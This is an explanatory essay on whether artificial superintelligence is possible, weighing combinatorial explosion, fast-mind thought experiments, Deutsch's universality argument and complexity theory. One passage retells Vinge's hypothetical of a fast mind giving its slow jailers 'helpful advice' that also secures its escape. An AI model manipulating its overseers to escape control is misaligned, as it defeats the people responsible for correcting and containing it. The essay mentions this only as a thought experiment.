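# Whether artificial superintelligence is possible, given combinatorial explosion and the limits of algorithms

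## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all kinds of thinking. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system can exist, and much of the disagreement is about speed. Electronic components switch millions of times faster than neurons, so one can imagine a machine that thinks much as a person does, only a million times faster. Sceptics argue that this machine would be quicker but not a better thinker. Many problems get harder so steeply as they grow that, on this view, a millionfold speed advantage would let the machine solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Their opponents reply that good thinkers usually find methods that avoid this difficulty, and that there is no obvious reason to suppose people have already found the best methods.

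### What would count as superintelligence

Most writers start from the definition in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes it, a superintelligence is a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. That excludes a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else. The definition leaves open how much "greatly" is and which humans are the comparison. A machine that outdoes the average person at everything could still be far less capable than one that outdoes the whole physics profession.

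In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for a system roughly as capable as one ordinary person.) An ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could match an ASI at anything by first building one and then giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a higher bar, on which help from a large group of people must make virtually no difference to the system's performance, but they kept the test against experts.

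Both definitions concern only results, so a system may achieve them by any method. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 years of labour. One simulated expert running a million times faster than a person does a million years of thinking in a calendar year. If a problem required only thinking time, the simulated expert could pass the test without having any thought beyond a human expert's ability. It is therefore consistent to believe that ASI is possible and that machines will only ever think faster than people, never better. However, it is a large assumption that thinking time is enough, and the sceptic's case is largely an attack on it.

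### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that work together and outperform any existing group of people. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far better at thinking.

*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes how the three forms differ. A collective superintelligence does well on jobs that split into parts its members can do in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Ten people searching the internet for one fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person working at ten times the speed will find it ten times sooner. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks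 that people in practice cannot do at all, and Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals. He adds that any of the three forms could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even though each is directly suited to different tasks. A sceptic should resist this last claim, because a merely fast mind can build a better one only if better minds are possible and fast human-like thinking is enough to find them.

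The line between speed and quality is also less sharp than it looks. An early transhumanist *FAQ* reserved the name "strong superintelligence" for minds that are qualitatively superior as well as faster, since a dog's brain would still be a dog's brain if it ran faster, but warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut. One reason to doubt the distinction is that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand. Given unlimited time, a person could therefore produce whatever a quality superintelligence produces, so the difference in quality seems to be only a difference in speed.

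The distinction between quality and speed of thought holds if one counts steps. Quality is what a mind can grasp or solve in a feasible number of steps, and speed is how quickly it takes them. If one mind needs a thousand steps to solve a problem and another needs more steps than it could take in the lifetime of the universe, they differ in quality, even if the first mind takes its steps more slowly.

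### Three senses of "possible"

People who argue about whether ASI is possible often have different obstacles in mind.

One sense concerns what physics and logic allow. Genewein and colleagues list the main constraints: the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, the amount of information that a finite space can hold, and theorems about what no program can compute or prove. These constraints show that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but people are subject to them too, so they do not show that an ASI would be anywhere near our level. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) stresses that the mathematical limits concern guarantees over all inputs or within a fixed system of proof, and do not rule out solving many individual cases.

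In a further sense, ASI is possible only if researchers, or their machines, can find methods for building it, since physics may permit a mind that nobody knows how to make. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, distinguishes several limits for this reason. The best possible neural network might fall far short of the best possible use of the same computing power, and a shortage of data might stop a system from improving well before it reaches any limit on intelligence itself. Genewein and colleagues discuss a similar worry, the "abstraction barrier", which is that systems that learn mainly from human ideas may be unable to form new concepts. This is a hypothesis about present methods, and even if it is true, other methods might avoid the barrier.

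In a third sense, a task is possible only if the computation it requires can be finished in practice. Perfect chess is possible in the first two senses but not in this one. The rules permit it, and a competent programmer can write a program that examines every line of play to the end, but nobody will ever finish running that program. The sceptic suspects that much of what people expect from ASI is impractical for the same reason.

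People who claim that ASI is possible often also claim that it would arrive explosively. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at everything intellectual would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer one. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats how far AI can exceed people and how easily it could get there as separate questions. ASI might arrive after a century of slow work, and Ord points out that a rapid rise could level off significantly below the limits of intelligence. Ord also finds that the most extreme kind of growth, where capability grows towards infinity by a fixed date, requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. ASI does not depend on meeting this demanding condition. Showing that experiments and chip factories would slow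 the process gives a reason to expect ASI later, but no reason to think it impossible.

### Combinatorial explosion, search and heuristics

The chess example illustrates the sceptic's main argument, which rests on combinatorial explosion. In a combinatorial explosion, the number of possibilities grows so fast as a problem gets larger that checking them all becomes impossible. If a player has *b* options at each turn and looks *d* turns ahead, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> lines of play to consider. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) puts *b* at about 35 for chess and *d* at about 80, which gives roughly 10<sup>123</sup> lines. A computer a million times faster than today's could search fewer than four turns further in the same time, because 35<sup>4</sup> is more than a million.

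The idea became prominent in the history of AI because of a British funding decision. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI research, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. His survey, which took two months, appeared with comments from other scientists in the 1973 *Lighthill Report*, by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues. He found disappointment throughout the field and identified one general cause, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. In automatic theorem proving, he wrote, it was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". The report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

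Lighthill also saw that heuristics could make search work. Search, in computing, means going through possibilities until a good enough one turns up, and exhaustive or "brute-force" search goes through them all. A heuristic is a rule or learned judgement that finds good answers without checking every possibility, but without a guarantee. A route-finding program, for instance, might store an estimate of how near each point is to the goal and explore the most promising points first. In the programs of 1972, people supplied those estimates. Lighthill concluded that heuristics depended on human intelligence, and that their success was therefore a setback for the grander hopes of AI. If he was right, machines could use human heuristics but never improve on them.

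John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, replied for the field in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. Under that definition, a heuristic can come from any source. Later programs support McCarthy on this point. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own play.

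Lighthill also thought that combinatorial explosion would prevent a machine from learning to recognise the words of many different speakers unless the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. Phones now transcribe ordinary conversation. He was right that combinations of sounds multiply very fast, but he wrongly assumed that a recogniser has to deal with them all.

Some combinatorial explosions may have no such shortcut. McCarthy held that the processes of problem solving depend more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If a problem has no shortcut, it has none for a machine either. Genewein and colleagues think that brute force fails on virtually everything beyond toy problems, but they also note that a method gains efficiency by building in assumptions about its problems, and that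 these assumptions can limit how well it does across problems in general.

### Speed against method

Suppose that a task involves *n* yes-or-no choices and that the only known method is to check all 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. A machine that can make about 10<sup>15</sup> checks in the time available can handle *n* = 50. Each extra choice doubles the work, and a million is roughly 2<sup>20</sup>, so a machine a million times faster can handle about *n* = 70. *Superintelligence 5* puts the advantage of electronic components over neurons at ten million to one, which would add about 23 choices on this task.

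If the original machine used a method that needs only 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> checks, it could handle *n* up to about 363, because 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> equals 2<sup>50</sup> when *n* = 50 × log 2 / log 1.1. To handle that size by checking every combination, the machine would have to run about 10<sup>94</sup> times faster.

| Checks needed | Original machine reaches | Machine a million times faster reaches |
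|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>*n*</sup> | *n* = 50 | *n* = 70 |
| 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> | *n* = 363 | *n* = 508 |

Sceptics point to the top row, where speed alone adds little and even ever larger budgets don't help much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year and investment in hardware about 2.5 times, so total computing power grows nearly fourfold. On the 2<sup>*n*</sup> task, that adds about two choices a year. This arithmetic underlies one common form of scepticism, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) expresses as the claim that intelligence does not simply scale with computing power. Sceptics can add that the second row also explodes, only later, and that the example assumes a better method, which may not exist for some problems. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for the problems they call NP-hard, which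 are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Their opponents read down the columns and point out that a better method took the original machine from 50 choices to 363, and that finding better methods is a large part of thinking. A mind that has the 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> method is better in quality, in the sense defined above, than one that doesn't. Speed also helps more under the better method, where the same millionfold increase adds 145 choices instead of 20. A fast mind also has more time to look for methods.

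A sceptic can reply that looking for a method is itself a search, through a space of possible methods far larger than any chess tree, and may face its own combinatorial explosion. This is a fair objection to the idea that speed will automatically produce new methods. It is less clear that it limits AI to anywhere near human level, since people have found many good methods while searching only a tiny part of that space.

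## Thought experiments about fast minds

Philosophers and computer scientists have used thought experiments about sped-up minds, most often a dog's, to argue about whether a faster mind would find better methods or only use its old ones faster. Nobody can test this by running a human brain at a million times its normal speed.

### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight if a dog's mind ran at very high speed. He expected machines more intelligent than people by 2030, and he used the dog to suggest that most writers imagined them too modestly, as human minds running faster. He called that "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would be a more profound change, though he found it hard to say what it would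 be like.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) used the dog differently, to argue that speed alone will not bring about the runaway self-improvement that Good had suggested. A faster dog, he argued, is still unlikely to play chess. He quoted a 2008 remark by the psychologist Steven Pinker that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Walsh also drew on complexity theory and diminishing returns to argue against runaway self-improvement. But he still expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, even if people had to program much of it painfully themselves.

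In his later book *2062*, extracted on Scroll.in, Walsh adds that a dog has no complex language and that a faster one would still dream of squirrels and sticks. It would have these thoughts sooner, but they would probably not be much deeper.

To count against ASI, a conclusion Walsh does not draw, the argument would have to run roughly as follows:

1. A dog cannot learn chess, and running its mind faster would not change that.
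2. Other minds are like the dog's in this respect, so that running a mind faster never gives it a kind of thought that it lacked before.
3. Therefore a human-like mind running a million times faster would have no thoughts beyond human reach.

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) doubts even the claim about the dog, noting that nobody has done the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers using new methods and more time have taught complex skills to people whom others had given up on. He argues that a dog has a neural network much like ours, so with thousands of years of lessons it might play a decent game. To the objection that dogs lack the right brain structures, he replies that some people are missing much of their brain and still think almost normally. He also compares the dog to an Intel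 286, a 1980s computer chip that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. He adds that a faster mind would score higher on IQ tests because they have time limits.

Yampolskiy is right that the claim about the dog is an intuition, but his examples don't support his case well enough. The old chip could recognise speech at a higher speed only because a programmer had already written speech-recognition software for it. Nobody has written chess software for a dog's brain, and whether the brain could acquire some is the point in dispute. The lessons have a similar problem, since the teacher already knows chess. If a dog learned the game from a patient human, that would show that dogs can learn more than we think, but not that a fast dog left to itself would arrive at anything new. Yampolskiy also points out that IQ tests reward speed, but Walsh would probably agree.

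The claim about other minds is weaker than the claim about the dog. Even over a thousand years, dogs pass on almost nothing they learn, whereas people record, teach and correct what they know. Europeans in 1500 had much the same brains as their descendants in 1900, but no calculus and no theory of electricity. Human thinking sometimes leads, over time, to ideas that nobody could have had at the start, so a faster human-like mind might reach such ideas sooner. Walsh anticipates this objection, arguing that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster clock may not shorten. That is plausible for experience of the physical world, where events happen at their own pace, but less plausible for what a mind can learn from books or its own calculations.

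Time does not guarantee progress either. The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, notes that our ancestors' way of life barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years, although he thinks their brains were adequate. He blames cultures that trained every child to dread new ideas. If he is right, a fast mind with bad habits could think for a very long time without making progress.

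Even if the dog argument were sound, it would show only that speed alone is not enough for superintelligence. Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Anyone who says that people have thoughts no dog could have at any speed accepts that minds differ in quality, which raises the question of why human minds should be the limit.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

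Deutsch has an answer, which is that human minds have already reached the top level. His argument has four steps:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of basic operations, meaning simple steps that combine into every possible computation, can emulate any other computer if it has enough time and memory.
3. The human brain is a computer of this sort.
4. Therefore people can think anything that a machine can think, subject only to limits of speed and memory.

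Deutsch adds that technology can make humans and machines equal in both speed and memory, so he considers it a mistake to fear that machines will one day be to us as we are to insects.

The astrophysicist Martin Rees suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He wrote that if our brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He regards the claim that we would fail even with that help as tantamount to believing in the supernatural, because it implies that part of the world has no explanation we could ever reach. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone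 can explain.

He defended the same position in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. If some aliens had a special part of the brain for grasping ideas that we cannot grasp, Deutsch said, that part must compute something, so engineers could build a device that computes the same thing and connect it to a human brain. He guessed that an ape's brain could hold a fully human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. So the difference between an ape and a person lies mainly in the program. The same would presumably be true of Vinge's rewired dog.

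Deutsch's view supports both sides of the dispute over ASI. It rules out any higher kind of mind, and so any machine with thoughts that people could never understand. But it also implies that a human-like mind with enough time could understand anything explicable, so a machine that only thinks faster could eventually understand everything that any ASI could. Such a machine doesn't worry Deutsch, because he expects people to speed up their own thinking with the same technology. This is a forecast about engineering, and universality does not imply it. Until the forecast comes true, a machine with a large lead in speed and memory could be an ASI by its results, since Genewein and colleagues' test compares it with human experts who have the technology of 2010.

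The argument also leaves out where programs come from. A person who wants to emulate a better thinker needs that thinker's program, and universality does not guarantee that she can find it. Even if she has it, she may not have time to run it. If the program takes an hour on a computer that performs 10<sup>15</sup> steps a second, a person working with a pencil at one step a second would need more than 100 billion years, about eight times the age of the universe. Two universal computers can therefore differ in quality of thought as much as two programs can.

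Participants in the online discussion raised a different objection, that computing is not understanding. One said that, with an endless notebook, they could work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than an exponential, without grasping the result. Another said that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without any idea why he was doing it. On this view, any understanding belongs to the person and the notebook together.

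A defender of Deutsch answered that Deutsch never equated universal explainers with universal computers, since he treats being an explainer as something more. That seems a fair reading. But then the argument about computers no longer establishes that people are universal explainers, and Deutsch's case depends mostly on his reply to Rees, which infers "this has no explanation" from "people cannot understand this" without enough support. A kindergarten child cannot understand how a transistor works, yet transistors are not supernatural. Deutsch would say that the child can grow up. Rees and Deutsch disagree about whether an adult could always "grow up" in the same way, by adding hardware. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* takes Rees's side, arguing that natural selection shaped our minds for reproducing and never for understanding black holes.

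Other critics accept universality in principle but deny that it matters much in practice. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all general-purpose computers are equally capable, although some have far more memory and speed than others. It also objects that a radically augmented person would have a different kind of intelligence, so her success would tell us little about ours. Patel asked about differences between people. More than a fifth of Americans in one literacy survey could not find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he wondered whether they could all have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the obstacle for so many people must be their software, meaning what they had learned, and that brain defects explain only the extreme cases. This answer protects the theory but makes it hard to say what evidence would count against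 it.

### The ant with notebooks

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen uses an imagined ant to illustrate the gap between what is possible in principle and in practice. Branwen considers the argument that humans can think whatever an AI can think, because both can compute the same things. By that reasoning, an ant could understand human civilisation if it had billions of years and whole galaxies of notebooks. No such ant has existed or will exist. Even if one did, its understanding would be more in the notebooks than in the ant, and somebody would have had to set the ant up to use them well.

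According to this argument, the ant and the human could in principle compute the same things, but real minds have little time and memory, so equal universality does not bring equal understanding. This seems right, and if so, a proof of universality does not by itself show that machines must stay near our level.

The thought experiment does not show that an ASI would be as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, because ants cannot use notebooks, while people have used them for thousands of years and now have computers as well. How much these tools help people understand a phenomenon depends on the length of its explanation. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.6 billion words in sixty years. If the shortest explanation of some phenomenon were longer than that, nobody could read it in a lifetime, let alone hold it in mind, so the limit on how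 much people can read would also limit what they can understand. The best explanations people have, such as the laws of physics, are very short. Perhaps phenomena in general have short explanations, or perhaps people have found only the explanations that are short enough for them to grasp.

A mind that read 10,000 times faster would finish the 2.6 billion words in a little over two days. If it also had enough memory, it would understand things that no unaided person could, even though it thought the same way we do.

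### Ten thousand times faster, in billions of copies

The figure of 10,000 comes from *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both have long warned about the dangers of ASI. They start from the ten-million-to-one speed advantage of electronic switching over neurons and suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, which leaves an advantage of 10,000 to one. At this speed, a mind would do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes and the thinking of a forty-year career in about 35 hours.

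They offer this as a rough bound on what physics allows, not a design for a machine. It covers the signal a neuron sends but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, though they would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand sequential steps. It also counts only switching, not the time signals take to travel between the parts of a large machine. The true factor could be much smaller than 10,000 and still be very large by human standards.

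Vinge was interested in stronger minds, but he also took speed alone seriously. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the jailers, and over some years the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that also led to escape. Vinge also suspected that such a mind would burn out within weeks of outside time, and that any mind of fixed capacity would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would live through three thousand years in under four months. Operators can remedy this in software, though not in people, by restarting it from a saved copy and giving it its predecessor's notes.

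Genewein and colleagues imagine engineers running millions or billions of copies of human-level systems, each copy orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would not amount to ASI, even if no single copy were better than a human. Their conclusion holds only if human-level AI is possible, there is enough computing power to run so many fast copies, and the copies together would outperform any group of human experts at virtually everything.

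Genewein and colleagues multiply the growth in computing hardware by the gains from more efficient algorithms, and estimate that effective computing power rises about tenfold a year. After ten years at that rate, there could be ten billion copies of an AI for each one that can run today, which is more than the human population. They warn that the estimate is uncertain and that the trend may not last. But the argument holds with far fewer copies. Ten copies running at 10,000 times human speed would do as much work in one year as ten thousand experts do in ten years.

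The premise about performance is harder to assess, because years of work are not interchangeable. Genewein and colleagues note that extra copies do not raise the intelligence of any individual copy, and they leave open how much a group of near-identical systems gains by working together. Shared errors can eliminate the gain. If 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge, when they all make the same errors. Human research groups benefit from their members' different training and prejudices. Copies could specialise by studying different subjects, but they might still share a blind spot that none of them could notice.

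The copies would still face combinatorial explosion. A billion minds at 10,000 times human speed have 10<sup>13</sup> times the thinking capacity of one person. On the task from the previous section, where each extra yes-or-no choice doubles the work, they could handle about 43 more choices than one person in the same time. They would also have to wait for the results of experiments on living things or economies, which run at their own speed.

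Human experts face the same obstacles as fast copies of a human-level AI, and ASI only has to beat the experts. The copies should win easily wherever a field advances because capable people put in more years of thought. Both the copies and the experts would fail where progress requires an idea that no human-level thinker would ever have. Someone who accepts human-level AI but argues that ASI is impossible therefore needs to show that the copies could not be made fast, numerous or varied enough, since the thought experiment already assumes that each copy is only as clever as a person.

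### How far brains are from physical limits

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue more generally that machines could be far more intelligent than people, because human brains are nowhere near the limits of what physics permits and machines could get much closer. They say physics allows geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than we do, never sleep, copy themselves and trade experiences, even without any improvement in the quality of their thinking. They add that small advantages can be decisive, as when the Spanish conquistadors overcame other societies without having better brains.

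The argument is convincing about speed, sleep and copying, which depend directly on hardware, but less so about the quality of thought. Knowing how fast a transistor switches doesn't tell us whether there are better ways of thinking than ours. Walsh points out that intelligence may have its own limits, which appear only in the behaviour of a whole complex system. His example is Dunbar's number, an observed relation between the size of primates' brains and of their social groups, which puts the limit for people at between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to any such limit, and little reason to think the limit must be far above us.

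The brain's evolutionary history gives some reason to think it could be improved on. As *Scientific American* points out against Deutsch, the brain did not evolve for scientific discovery. Deutsch holds that there was little or no evolutionary pressure for the ability to innovate, because progress was too slow for anyone to benefit from it in a lifetime, and that brains evolved to preserve cultural knowledge. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such a brain were also the best possible one for proving theorems. Deutsch can accept this and still say that the improvements would only be in speed, memory and knowledge, but those might be enough for ASI by results.

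### Whether the step from dog to human is one of a kind

People can do things that a dog could not do however fast it thought. Most of these disagreements are about whether the step from dog minds to human minds was the last of its kind or one of many.

Deutsch thinks the jump to human intelligence was the last. In his view, the general ability to explain things arrives all at once, so a mind either has it or does not. Yampolskiy mentions a related reason for regarding human level as special: under the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can. Walsh, by contrast, places human intelligence on a wide spectrum from cockroaches through mice to us, and expects us to learn from AI that we are nothing special. *The Universality Misconception in AI* (2025) likewise describes a continuum from chess programs through people to an ideal explainer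 that no finite system could be.

Animals are the only available evidence on whether creativity comes in degrees, and they don't settle the question, because both sides can describe the same behavior in their own terms. Patel described a cat that seems to work out that pulling down on a handle will open a door, then climbs onto a countertop and jumps at the handle to test the idea. If this is a small amount of creativity, then creativity comes in degrees and people may have only a moderate amount. Deutsch replied that the cat creates no explanation and is running a sophisticated inherited program, the same one that lets it jump onto branches.

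Imagining a higher mind does not help show whether there are levels of thought above ours. To show that there are, someone would have to give an example of a thought that people cannot have, and nobody can do that. The lack of examples is no evidence for Deutsch's view that there are no such levels, since a dog could not give an example of a thought beyond dogs. Computer scientists have, however, proved some theorems about which problems stay hard for every possible method.

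## What complexity theory proves about combinatorial explosion

Computational complexity theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Its theorems cover every possible algorithm, including any that an ASI might invent, so they could support scepticism about ASI better than intuition does. But some of the field's most important claims are conjectures, and many of its theorems concern guarantees for every input, which practical problems often don't require.

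### 3-SAT, P and NP

A puzzle that computer scientists call 3-SAT illustrates what they mean by a hard problem. An instance consists of some variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause offers three conditions, and at least one of them must hold. The question is whether any true/false setting of the variables satisfies all the clauses at once. With variables *x*, *y* and *z*, an instance might have these clauses:

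1. *x* or *y* or *z*
2. (not *x*) or *y* or (not *z*)
3. *x* or (not *y*) or *z*
4. (not *x*) or (not *y*) or *z*

Making all three variables false breaks clause 1. Making *x* and *z* true and *y* false breaks clause 2. Making all three true satisfies every clause, so the answer is yes. Each clause excludes exactly one of the eight possible settings, so the answer would be no for an instance with all eight possible clauses.

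A computer can check a proposed setting by going through the clauses once. Finding a setting is harder, because *n* variables have 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no choices. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions an algorithm from 1985 that is faster than trying them all and needs only about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup> steps. A machine that could check every setting of 50 variables could handle about 72 variables with this algorithm.

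The puzzle becomes easy if each clause has two conditions instead of three. In the clause "*x* or *y*", if *x* is false, *y* must be true, so a program can follow the chain of forced choices to see whether it ends in a contradiction. In a clause with three conditions, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, so the chain branches.

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and the class NP contains those for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. 3-SAT is in NP and is also NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm can translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT. Computer scientists proved this in the early 1970s. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give fast algorithms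 for every problem in NP, including questions about timetables, packing and whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length.

### Proof and conjecture

Nobody has proved that 3-SAT lacks a fast algorithm. If it has one, then P = NP, which remains an open question. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and a single success would bring every problem in NP into P. Gasarch finds the second reason more compelling but says that neither is a proof.

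Mathematicians have proved that combinatorial explosion is unavoidable for some other problems. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess extended to boards of any size. They showed that any algorithm that can decide who wins from every position must take exponentially many steps in the hardest cases. Their proof doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. However, the theorem describes how the difficulty grows with the board, so it sets no limit on how well anyone can play on the usual 64 squares.

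### The argument against ASI

Walsh used complexity theory in his case against runaway self-improvement. He argued that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still, and that some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, however much computing power it has.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen reconstructs a longer argument from essays by the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold in order to attack it. It concerns the effects AI would have on the world, but it is easy to adapt to the question of whether ASI is possible:

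1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent, such as planning and proving theorems, are NP-hard or worse.
2. An agent can solve such a task only when it is small.
3. So the best possible agent can solve only slightly larger cases than a good one.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards, with small consequences in the long run.
5. Therefore an ASI would achieve little more than people do.

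Naam gives the example of chemistry, where molecules are still hard to simulate even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. The argument is attractive because it makes no assumption about how the machine works, so it applies equally to a fast human-like mind, a billion copies of one, and a mind unlike ours. Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers every premise questionable or false.

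### How people solve NP-hard problems

Premise 1 relies on theorems about the worst case. If P and NP differ, no algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but an algorithm may still be fast on nearly every instance that anyone wants to solve. 3-SAT is again an example. Branwen notes that programmers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and theorem proving, and that some planning problems translate into instances with millions of variables and clauses. The hardest instances seldom come up in this work.

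The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but researchers have solved an instance of that size exactly. Exact solvers examine almost none of the routes. They calculate a lower limit on the length of all routes with certain features. If they have already found a route shorter than that limit, they can discard all the routes with those features at once.

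People who can accept a slightly worse answer can tackle much larger problems. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. That difference would add less than five kilometres to a journey of 10,000 kilometres. Most of the computing effort often goes into removing the last fraction of a per cent, which a delivery company may not care about.

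Particular problems also have structure that a general method does not use. A program that sorts items by comparing them in pairs needs about *n* log *n* comparisons, but a program designed for whole numbers within a limited range can sort them in about *n* steps. Sometimes an agent can solve a different problem instead. If engineers cannot make a warehouse robot see as well as a person does, they can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Branwen's best example comes from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. An agency that cannot solve the mathematical problem behind a cipher can steal the key, plant a flaw in the software or tamper with a computer while it is in the post.

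These examples show that a task can be NP-hard and still be manageable in practice, so premise 1 does not follow from the theorems. They do not show that every useful task is manageable. A drug designer, for example, has no guarantee that her problem has easy cases or helpful structure.

The travelling salesman figures also support a good reply from the sceptic, that an ASI would have almost no room to improve on what people already do nearly perfectly. If a known route is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, even an ASI could not shorten it by more than that. Such problems are unusual, though, because mathematicians can calculate how far the best known answer could be from the best possible one. Nobody can do this for medical research or the design of institutions, where the room for improvement might be very large.

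Premises 2 and 3 are weaker still. If a task takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, a machine a million times faster can solve a version a thousand times larger in the same time. The gain is small only when the number of steps grows exponentially, and even then premise 3 assumes that the best agent uses the same methods as everybody else. In the earlier example, a better method let the same machine handle 363 choices instead of 50. Branwen adds that careful programming and specialised chips can speed up the same algorithm by several orders of magnitude, and that an intelligent agent can acquire more computers. These extra resources help only a little on an exponential task, so the sceptic can accept both points. Better methods are a more serious problem for the sceptic, because complexity theory does not in general show that people already have the best ones.

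Premise 4 fails wherever a small lead decides who wins. A firm that finds a drug a month before its rival may get the patent. Small advantages can also compound. An investor who does 1 per cent better than others on each of 500 decisions, and reinvests the gains, ends up with about 145 times as much as they do. The premise is more plausible where rivals can copy a success, or where doing slightly better doesn't affect later opportunities.

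### Limits on heuristics

Walsh anticipated the reply that heuristics avoid the worst case. He agreed that much of AI applies them to intractable problems, but argued that there are also fundamental limits to how good heuristics can be. He wrote that there will be classes of problems that even a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well.

Suppose a host wants to divide guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. Computer scientists call this problem Max-Cut. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always separates at least about 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best division would. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), guaranteeing more than 16/17 of the best, or about 94.1 per cent, is NP-hard. For years nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a percentage between these two figures.

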